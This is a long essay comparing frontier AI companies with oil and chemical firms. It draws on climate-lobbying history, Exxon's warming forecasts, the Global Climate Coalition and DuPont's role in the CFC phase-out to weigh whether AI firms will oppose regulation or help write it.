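# What climate governance teaches about AI companies: greenwashing, industry opposition and whether private firms can serve public goals

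## Why AI companies are compared with oil companies

Since the early 1990s, governments have tried to limit greenhouse gas emissions through treaties, laws and company pledges, together known as climate governance. Much of this effort concerns a few very large firms that profit from selling fossil fuels. Researchers, campaigners and policy analysts now draw on that history to think about frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both kinds of company sell something many people want, and both may harm people who have no part in the sale. The history of climate governance also provides more than thirty years of evidence on what large firms do when a public goal would cost them money.

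### Private gains and costs to others

Economists call a cost of this kind an externality, meaning that it falls on people who neither chose the activity that causes it nor receive payment for it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the example of a home near a smokestack. The factory's owner counts the direct costs of production but not the neighbour's poorer quality of life or higher medical bills, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay for everything. Helbling calls greenhouse gas emissions the most pressing and complex case, since the whole world bears the damage and few mechanisms make those who profit from the emissions pay for it.

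The same reasoning applies to precaution. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The test is worth $100 million to society. But the company might stand to lose only $5 billion from the accident, because victims could not trace the harm to it or because it would go bankrupt before paying them all. The test would then be worth only $5 million to the company, and a manager who looks only at profit would skip it.

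In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) examined which harms of AI fit the definition. Their list includes higher electricity bills near data centres, lost jobs, cyberattacks and catastrophe. With catastrophe, private firms collect the gains from the most advanced models, while society and future generations share an improbable but very large risk. Nobody can measure that risk well, so it is harder to price than a tonne of carbon dioxide.

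Competition makes the problem worse. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. The review also notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that it remains unclear how far existing liability law covers such harms. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compared these harms to pollution and tobacco, but noted a lack of direct studies of how much AI companies invest in safety. The argument so far rests mostly on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

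Economists have two classic remedies for pollution. In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. In 1960 Ronald Coase showed that the parties can sometimes reach a settlement themselves. For example, a landlord might pay a factory to pollute less and recover the money through higher rents. As Helbling explains, such bargains need clear property rights, low transaction costs and good information on both sides, and they tend to fail when nobody can verify that a polluter has taken the precautions it promised. Verification is especially difficult in AI because outsiders often don't know what developers found in their internal tests.

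### Four ways of responding

A company under pressure to be more careful may only try to appear so. Greenwashing means misleading people into thinking that a company or product is better for the environment than it is. An oil company does this when it fills its advertisements with wind turbines but puts nearly all its investment into oil and gas. Similarly, safetywashing means misleading people into thinking that an AI company, product or piece of research does more for safety than it does. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of the tests that researchers use to measure AI safety, describes a common form. Scores on some of these tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can train a more capable model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

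Regulation can also go wrong through regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a law comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. For example, a licence may be so expensive that only the largest firms can afford one, which protects them from new competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The article argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, where companies know much more than their regulators and where a few firms hold most of the resources, and AI fits all of these conditions. The article does not conclude that all regulation is futile.

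In co-regulation, industry helps to write or carry out rules that a public authority can enforce. The aim is to use the industry's knowledge without giving up public control. One example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with the participation of AI companies. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces.

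### Thirty years of climate policy, three of AI policy

International climate policy began in earnest in 1992, when governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. It aimed to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere but imposed no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding targets, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, with no penalty for missing it. Perlo (2025) judged in *After Paris* that the Paris commitments had failed to avert global warming. None of these treaties binds companies, so governments had to impose any requirements on oil firms through national law, and the firms campaigned against them.

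AI policy has moved faster than climate policy and has dealt with the companies directly from the start. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made public promises to the US government on safety, security and trust, which are set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. No law obliges the companies to keep these promises. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

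American states came next. California's governor signed a law on frontier AI on September 29, 2025. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from developers of frontier models. New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that technology companies pressed the governor to soften it. The governor signed it in December only on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended law of March 2026 closely tracks California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, from January 1, 2027 it will require developers to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents.

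Meanwhile, a federal executive order of December 11, 2025 directed White House advisers to seek a federal law that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The administration later moved towards some oversight of its own. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for the developers of the most advanced models, narrower than many in Washington had expected, according to Duque (2026) in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*.

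The administration's next steps gave companies less choice. Before the order took effect, it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, then pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Anthropic's models returned on July 1. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a government that opposes regulation in principle but steers individual companies without clear rules. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary process but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that companies now, in effect, need the government's permission.

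By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In December, after the midterm elections, Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expected the patchwork of American AI laws to survive but thought a federal standard had become possible. At the end of 2026, a frontier AI company faces a statute in Europe, while in the United States it faces disclosure laws in a few states and an unpublished federal framework.

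### What earlier comparisons took from the climate record

Most writers who compare climate with AI focus on the risks. For example, in a 2026 article in Resources, a magazine on environmental and energy policy, a researcher on the energy transition draws four lessons for AI. The first comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's "fat tails" argument that even a small chance of a plausible catastrophe can justify strong policy. The other three concern the gains and losses from growth. Data centres need to benefit the towns that host them, as oil fields and the better solar projects do. A public fund could save part of the profits, as Norway and Alaska do with oil money. Governments should plan for displaced workers before the jobs disappear.

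The article also argues that without federal rules, no AI company has an incentive to slow down, yet AI companies have asked for federal action for years. Both can be true, since a firm may refuse to slow down alone and still welcome a rule that slows everyone.

An earlier essay, Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023), is more careful about where the analogy fails. Clean energy eventually became cheap enough to win customers who didn't care about the climate, and the essay expresses doubt that safe AI will ever have that advantage over unsafe AI. Warming is also easier to measure than the risks of AI. One advantage for AI safety is that many people who build the technology admit the danger, whereas few in the fossil fuel industry did for much of the climate movement's history. The essay also calls the cost of AI safety trivial compared with the trillions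 needed to rebuild the energy system. But that estimate leaves out the income companies would lose by releasing models later, which is the cost most likely to make them oppose a rule.

Josephine Schwab, a researcher on AI safety governance, has argued in two forum essays that people working on AI neglect climate policy's lessons about acting early and under uncertainty. When a reader asked what anyone should do differently, Schwab conceded that the argument was more diagnosis than prescription, then proposed legally binding capability tests before release, treaties that penalize countries for leaving, and campaigns that work through existing political channels. The model for the treaties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protected the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that did not join. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to scientific consensus,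 available substitutes for the harmful chemicals and financial help for poorer countries. AI has no obvious equivalent of those substitutes.

Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, which predates the final text of the EU AI Act, gives three reasons why governments regulate AI weakly: power has shifted from public to private hands, most states fear driving innovation abroad, and international cooperation works badly, with the climate crisis as the prime example. The essay mentions climate only in that example, and its main model is the international agency that oversees nuclear energy. The Resources author takes the companies' request for rules as sincere, but the Just Security author suspects that the largest firms want friendly regulation partly because it would raise their competitors' costs.

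Comparisons of the companies themselves are rarer. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns against relying on self-regulation in AI because voluntary climate commitments have a poor record. The fullest comparison is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), in which Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 patterns by which corporations get public bodies to serve corporate interests. They searched 100 articles published around the EU's negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fit these patterns. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or contested readings of existing law. Because the count comes from press coverage, it doesn't measure how often the companies got their way. The study looks to campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries for ways to resist corporate influence.

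Cigarette executives agreed in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies instead talk constantly about the dangers of their own future products. If that is right, anyone who watches only for denials of harm will miss what the AI industry is doing.

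### Three predictions about the companies

The first view is that AI companies will fight regulation as oil companies fought climate policy, because effective rules would cut their profits. The second is that they can be partners in making the rules, because they have knowledge that regulators need and several of their chief executives called for regulation in 2026. The third is that this support is dangerous, because the largest companies will use it to write rules that suit them.

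All three can explain why a company endorses a weak law, so distinguishing between them requires other evidence. One test is whether safety rules threaten an AI company's business as deeply as carbon limits threaten an oil company's. An oil company cannot sell its main product without contributing to climate change, while an AI company might be able to sell a safer model. Another test is whether the industry acts as a bloc. Partnership requires at least some firms to depart from the rest of the industry and support rules that burden them, and a sceptic will ask whether those rules burden their rivals more.

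The views also differ on whether outsiders can check companies' claims about safety, and whether companies will keep their promises once doing so becomes expensive. The remaining disagreements are about government. If oil companies changed course only under taxes, binding standards or lawsuits, then inviting AI companies to cooperate will achieve little without similar pressure. And if regulators cannot learn what they need from the industry without coming to depend on it, even a binding rule may end up serving the companies it was meant to restrain.

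## The view that AI companies will fight regulation as oil companies did

Some people expect AI companies to fight regulation as oil companies did. Exxon's scientists understood global warming by the late 1970s, but Exxon and many other firms spent the following decades opposing laws that would have limited emissions. People who hold this view think the firms acted for ordinary commercial reasons, and that AI companies will act similarly because they have similar reasons.

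### What Exxon's scientists projected

In 2015, journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about "potentially catastrophic" warming since at least 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested the company's temperature forecasts against the temperatures that followed. They read 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists, and found 16 forecasts in 12 of these texts. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of the forecasts with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside researchers.

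The first test compared the predicted rate of warming with the observed rate, usually from the year of the document to 2019. A forecast passed if the difference was within statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 passed. Of the six that failed, two were too high and four were too low.

A forecaster may understand the climate well but guess wrongly how much fossil fuel people will burn, so the second test allowed for that. It used radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. For each forecast, and for the real climate, the researchers calculated:

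implied warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The figure of 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Twelve of the 16 forecasts passed this test. Some documents gave several scenarios, and counting each graph or table only once changes the pass rates slightly, so Supran and colleagues report that 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate.

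The forecasts predicted an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, the same as academic and government models within the margin of error. The researchers also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100 percent means it matched the observations perfectly and zero means it did no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, which made climate change a national issue, scored between 38 and 66 percent.

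Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not yet understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still spoke of uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

Nobody in 1982 could have known that the forecasts would prove accurate, so their accuracy alone doesn't show that executives lied. It is more damaging that Exxon's forecasts were about as uncertain as those of academic models, so they gave executives no reason to be more doubtful in public than other scientists were. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but the documents they used are public.

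### The Global Climate Coalition

Exxon was one part of a wider campaign. In 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business group, set up the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. The Montreal Protocol had just forced cuts on the chemical industry, and other industries wanted to avoid the same treatment. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from its tax filings, testimony to Congress, press coverage and archives. The coalition grew from 16 member organisations to 79 in two years. On average, utilities and coal, steel and rail companies made up about 45 percent of its members and oil and gas companies only about 15 percent, though the American Petroleum Institute represented all the major oil firms.

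The coalition argued mainly that the science was uncertain, that cuts would damage the economy, and that developing countries would have to make cuts too. Within weeks of its founding, it released a study predicting that industry's power costs would rise 20 percent if the United States cut emissions by a fifth. One economist who worked on its later studies admitted that much of the cost of doing nothing had been deliberately left out of them.

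The coalition was willing to support climate policy as long as it required nothing of its members. It urged the Senate to approve the 1992 climate treaty after the treaty emerged without binding cuts. The next year it lobbied for President Clinton's national climate plan to rely on voluntary measures, and the final plan did.

By the end of 1995 the scientific argument had become hard to maintain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that humans were having a discernible influence on the climate. The coalition's own advisers agreed. In a draft guide to the science, Lenny Bernstein of Mobil wrote that the basis for the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied", according to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*. He also found the theories of two prominent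 sceptics unconvincing. The coalition cited both sceptics in its bulletin that same month, and its members cut the section rebutting them before it released the guide. The draft became public years later through a lawsuit.

The coalition then joined an attack on Ben Santer, lead author of the chapter behind the panel's conclusion. Critics accused him of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The panel's chair defended Santer, and governments in the climate talks endorsed the report. A panel official told Brulle that the attack had been "totally ineffective".

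The economic argument was more successful. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or spare developing countries from emissions cuts. The coalition had helped two senators gather support for the measure. It then worked with other trade associations on a $13 million advertising campaign to tell Americans that the planned treaty was not global and would raise petrol prices. The Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol that December but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. The talking points for a June 2001 White House meeting with the coalition credited its members with some influence on Bush's decision.

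That is good evidence that the coalition mattered, but it can't show how much. Brulle notes that many other groups opposed climate policy at the same time, and a unanimous vote suggests that senators had their own reasons. BP left in 1996, and most of the other big oil companies followed before the coalition closed.

### The 1998 communications plan

After Kyoto, some in the industry decided they had neglected the science. In April 1998, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute circulated a draft plan to a group that included staff from Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company and several conservative think tanks. Walker (1998) complained in *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* that industry had "ceded the science and fought on the economic issues". He thought this strategy made the United States look selfish and pushed its negotiators into concessions.

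The plan aimed to convince most Americans that climate science was seriously uncertain. It called for recruiting and training five scientists who had not taken part in the public debate, sending them to brief reporters, and supplying newspapers with a steady flow of opinion articles. A new data centre, with a budget of $5 million over at least two years, would challenge the findings of the United Nations panel. Another $300,000 would pay for outreach to politicians, industry leaders and schools. Walker suggested measuring progress by the share of news articles that questioned the science and the number of teachers and students reached.

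The plan soon became public, and a member of Congress criticised it on the House floor on April 27 (Congressional Record, 1998). It was a draft that still needed funding, so it shows what its authors wanted but doesn't show that anyone carried it out. Brulle found no sign of a major public relations campaign by the Global Climate Coalition or its advertising partner that year. Their members thought the Senate had already blocked the treaty and saw little reason to pay for more public relations.

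### From denying the science to delaying action

Open denial later became less common. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli, Levi and colleagues, 2020) lists 12 arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. They fall into four groups, summarised in the University of Leeds' *Discourses of delay*: others should act first, disruptive change is unnecessary, strong policies would do too much social harm, and it is already too late.

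In the United States, House Oversight and Senate Budget Committee Democrats (2024) described a similar change in the oil industry after investigating Exxon, Chevron, Shell, BP and two business associations for nearly three years. They concluded that the industry had moved from denial to a public relations campaign that, for example, promoted natural gas as a climate-friendly "bridge fuel", according to Axios' *Democrats unveil Big Oil report after 3-year investigation* (2024). Only Democratic staff worked on the report, so it is partisan, though it draws on the companies' own records.

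The shift was partly a change of emphasis. Companies had argued about cost from the start, so they could drop the claim that warming was uncertain and keep the rest of their case. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran quoted a 1989 Exxon strategy memo that advised the company to put more emphasis on "costs/political realities".

### What the lobbying achieved

Under American law, organisations that pay lobbyists must report how much they spend and on which issues. In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) searched the reports from 2000 to 2016 for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade" to estimate how much each sector spent on climate lobbying. If a tenth of a sector's reports mentioned climate one year, Brulle counted a tenth of its lobbying spending that year as climate lobbying.

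The total came to more than $2 billion, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent the most, at $554 million, followed by fossil fuel companies at $370 million and transport companies at $252 million. Together with the main business associations, these sectors outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1.

The timing of the spending is more revealing than the total, because companies spent the most when a binding law was close. Spending on climate lobbying never exceeded $50 million a year before 2007. It peaked at $362 million in 2009, when Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress and a climate law looked possible, and it fell sharply after Republicans won the House in 2010.

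Brulle's figures combine lobbying for climate laws with lobbying against them, and some companies supported such laws. For example, utilities that relied on natural gas expected to gain from emissions limits that would hurt their coal-burning rivals. The figures also don't show whether the money changed any votes.

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) tried to answer that last question for one bill, Waxman-Markey. The bill would have cut American emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020, mainly by capping total emissions and creating a market in permits. The House passed it in 2009, but it failed in the Senate the following year. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

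Meng and Rode first needed to know which companies stood to lose from the bill. They did not trust the companies' own statements, so they used a betting market where people bet on whether the bill would pass. If the market's estimate of the bill's chances rises by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fall by 1 percent as a result, investors seem to expect the bill to cost the company about 10 percent of its value. They made such estimates for the listed companies that lobbied on the bill and compared them with what each company spent on lobbying.

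They then put the results into a model of lobbying in which some companies spend money to raise a bill's chances and others spend to lower them. The two sides spent similar amounts, but spending by the expected losers, among them Marathon Oil, Ford and Boeing, was more effective than spending by the expected winners. In the model, lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

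The cost estimate follows from that drop of 13 percentage points. Gabbatiss (2019) explained in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* that earlier research had put the worldwide climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion. Thirteen percent of that is about $60 billion, which Meng and Rode count as the expected social cost of the lobbying.

Both numbers depend on the model, since nobody can observe how the Senate would have acted without lobbyists. Even without lobbying, the bill would have had only slightly better than even odds. Meng lists other reasons for its failure, including the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost Democrats the majority they needed to overcome a filibuster, and President Obama's decision to put health care first. The study supports the claim that lobbying substantially reduced the bill's chances, but it doesn't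 establish that lobbying caused the bill to fail.

Meng and Rode also found that giving more free permits to the companies that stood to lose would have weakened their opposition and made the bill more likely to pass. This fits the view that companies oppose a rule because of what it would cost them, and suggests they would oppose a cheaper rule less.

### Why AI companies might do the same

The argument applies to AI quite directly. A strict safety rule could force a company to delay a model, pay for outside tests or accept liability for accidents. Any of these could reduce its profits, so managers would have a reason to spend money on stopping the rule. Just as Exxon knew more about its research than the public did, they would also know more about their models than legislators do, and they could choose what to reveal.

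Brulle's figures suggest that companies fight hardest when a costly law is about to pass. If so, AI companies' friendliness towards regulation today is weak evidence of how they would respond to a law that could keep a model off the market. In a small example, technology companies pressed New York's governor to soften the state's bill.

The broadest evidence on AI companies comes from Birhane and colleagues, who counted patterns of capture in news coverage. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss reports about AI regulation and review earlier research, including work on the tobacco, drug and oil industries. From this they developed a list of 27 methods of capture in five categories.

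| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move to companies or own stakes in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting industry standards, recruiting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring laws, misreading them, retaliating against whistleblowers |
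| Influence on knowledge and public debate | 10 | Funding research, playing down risks, exaggerating what AI can do |

Elusion of law was the second most common category among the 249 instances in the 100 articles, after attempts to shape public debate. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17 percent of the articles and relied on contentious readings of them in 14 percent. Most of these cases concerned privacy, copyright, competition and labour law. They show companies resisting legal limits but don't directly show how the companies would treat a rule on dangerous models.

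About half of the articles also contained an argument used to justify the companies' influence. The most common, in 16 percent of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 percent. Next came appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an "AI race", and then claims that regulation makes an economy less competitive, which politicians often repeated.

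The study has several weaknesses as evidence for the oil comparison. Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure how much capture occurs. A quarter of the articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on the subject. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of those articles but in only 3 percent of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The Reuters sample is the better guide to ordinary news, though Birhane and colleagues still found at least one method of capture in 64 of its 75 articles.

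The categories were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35, they had no method in common. They then discussed their differences and dropped the cases on which they could not agree. This made the process more careful, but another pair of readers might have produced a rather different final list.

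The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* says the study's main finding is that AI companies use similar techniques to the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Some of that similarity comes from the method, because the researchers based their list of techniques partly on studies of those industries. The list also covers lobbying of any kind, so a company that asks for a stricter law could be counted the same way as one that asks for a weaker law. The study's definition of "Big AI" includes Apple, Amazon and Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The study is good evidence that large technology companies use many of the familiar tools of corporate influence, but much weaker evidence about what frontier AI companies want from safety regulation.

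### Companies that announce the danger

The main objection to the comparison is that oil companies denied that their product was dangerous, while AI company leaders often say that theirs could be. Much of the anger at Exxon comes from the gap between what its scientists wrote in private and what its executives said in public. An AI executive who has warned of catastrophe can't easily tell Congress later that there is nothing to regulate, and lawmakers can quote the warning back.

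But the climate record suggests that arguing about cost and fairness worked better than denying the science. Those arguments helped produce a unanimous Senate vote, while the attack on Santer failed. Even Walker, who wanted to cast doubt on the science, thought industry had fought Kyoto mainly on economic grounds. A company can therefore admit that a danger exists and still oppose every serious attempt to deal with it, by arguing that the rules cost too much, come too early or help foreign competitors.

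Birhane and colleagues found that the most common arguments in AI coverage are of this kind. "Regulation stifles innovation" is a claim about the harm rules do, and a company can make it without addressing whether AI is safe. The appeal to an AI race resembles the Global Climate Coalition's demand that developing countries cut their emissions too, since both make one country's action depend on another's. Some companies also accept that rules are needed but prefer voluntary pledges and codes of conduct, as the coalition did.

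Such arguments are sometimes right, which is a problem for this reply. Lamb and co-authors conceded in Carbon Brief's *How discourses of delay are used to slow climate action* that every argument for delay contains a grain of truth, and probably would not work without it. A badly written AI law could burden small developers and do little for safety. There is also more real uncertainty about AI than there was about warming by the late 1990s, because AI has no equivalent of the temperature record for checking forecasts of catastrophe. If every objection to a bill counts as obstruction, only complete agreement from companies could prove this view wrong.

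Internal documents settled the question for Exxon and the coalition, but Exxon's took decades to emerge and the coalition's took more than ten years. The coalition's policy positions were visible much sooner. For over a decade, it supported voluntary measures and opposed binding ones of every form. An AI company is following the coalition's example if it praises regulation in general but finds a reason to reject each enforceable version, even if it never denies that AI is dangerous. A company that objects to one bill but proposes a different binding rule that would significantly burden its own business is behaving differently.

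## The view that industry can be a partner in regulation

The best evidence that a company can help regulate its own product comes from the effort to save the ozone layer. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and DuPont, the world's largest producer, supported the treaty. Six months later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. People who see AI companies as possible partners hope for something similar. They think these companies have knowledge that regulators need, and that a rule binding every competitor would let each company be more careful without losing business.

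### How DuPont changed course

CFCs were cheap, nontoxic chemicals used to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel aerosol sprays and clean electronic parts. DuPont sold them under the name Freon. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) described the company's strategy in *There's Money in the Air*, with help from DuPont officials. They found that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

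In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were rising into the stratosphere and releasing chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for that research, which the chemical industry helped fund with $3 million to $5 million. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

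In 1975 Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other large consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then moved to phase out most aerosol uses. European governments let their own producers carry on, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting other uses of CFCs and eventually banning them. DuPont helped organise producers and users into a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist. The threat of regulation soon receded, because the Reagan administration disliked new regulation and reports from the National Academy of Sciences lowered the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent. DuPont also stopped funding its search for substitutes, because customers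 would not pay more for a new chemical while they could still buy the old one.

In 1985, British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began reviewing the evidence and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. That September DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) credits the company with single-handedly breaking the industry's united front. The Montreal Protocol followed a year later and required a 50 percent cut in production by 2000.

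Even then DuPont denied that deep cuts were urgent. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators on March 4, 1988, that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace account, quotes the letter at length. Later that month an international panel, whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced a plan to stop making CFCs entirely.

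### Why it changed

DuPont said it had followed the science, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. DuPont's account is partly true, since the company had made a promise in the 1970s and acted on it very quickly once the evidence was strong. But Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont had already begun moving towards substitutes in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole. They think the 1988 announcement mainly sped up a change already under way.

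Their own explanation starts with money. The most common CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, because the end of American aerosol sales left producers with too many factories and no power to raise prices. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Developing them would also take sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep smaller competitors out. Customers could bear the higher price. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute that costs ten times as much adds only $18 to its price.

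Still, no refrigerator maker would pay the extra $18 while its competitors used the cheap chemical, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". A limit on supply would raise the price of the remaining CFCs and push buyers towards the new products.

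The threat of an American law was new in 1986, and it explains DuPont's change of position that year better than the profit motive does. DuPont's CFC business had already been weak for years, and its scientists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but the company had shelved the research. The EPA was now saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had also sued the agency for failing to act on CFCs and won a settlement that required a decision by 1986, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. Without a treaty, American companies risked becoming the only ones barred from using CFCs.

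NRDC is describing the effect of its own lawsuit and may exaggerate it, but evidence from inside the industry supports its account. Steed and the director of the Alliance both believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. American producers had already lost customers to Europe after the aerosol restrictions, and DuPont made its support for the treaty conditional on assurances that European firms would gain no advantage from it.

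Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* puts more weight on technology, arguing that progress on alternatives began long before the treaty and made political action easier. Falkner adds that governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes on substitutes, so their view of what was feasible came largely from the chemical companies.

DuPont's research budget suggests that regulation was a major driver of its work on CFC substitutes. Falkner reports that the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, when it faced its first restrictions. It stopped the funding when the threat of regulation receded and restarted the programme in 1986. Spending then rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. The prospect of higher profits made a limit on CFCs tolerable to DuPont, but the company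 did little to pursue those profits until it expected a law.

The stronger evidence for partnership comes from the years after the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. Thirteen CFC producers from around the world pooled their tests of the toxicity and environmental effects of possible replacements, rather than obstructing the treaty at home as companies often do. In 1990 governments strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000, relying partly on the industry's evidence that substitutes would work. A year later DuPont executives urged the EPA to go faster, and President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995.

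### The same industry, a second time

Some of the new chemicals, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. About twenty years after the Montreal Protocol, DuPont backed a phase-out of HFCs too.

In 2015 the EPA tried to ban some uses of HFCs under the law Congress wrote to protect the ozone layer. A federal appeals court rejected the attempt, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In December 2020 Congress gave the agency clear authority in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires an 85 percent cut in the production and consumption of HFCs by 2036. Chemical makers, including Honeywell and the DuPont spin-off Chemours, supported the law.

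The chemical makers again had replacements to sell. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a newer family of coolants and that its chief executive met the head of the EPA in May 2017 to discuss them. According to the report, the company also wanted the agency's help in holding off competing coolants that were better for the environment. So the chemical makers' support for regulation was genuine in that they worked for a law that reduced emissions, but they also tried to influence which products would benefit from it.

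### Why a company might want a rule

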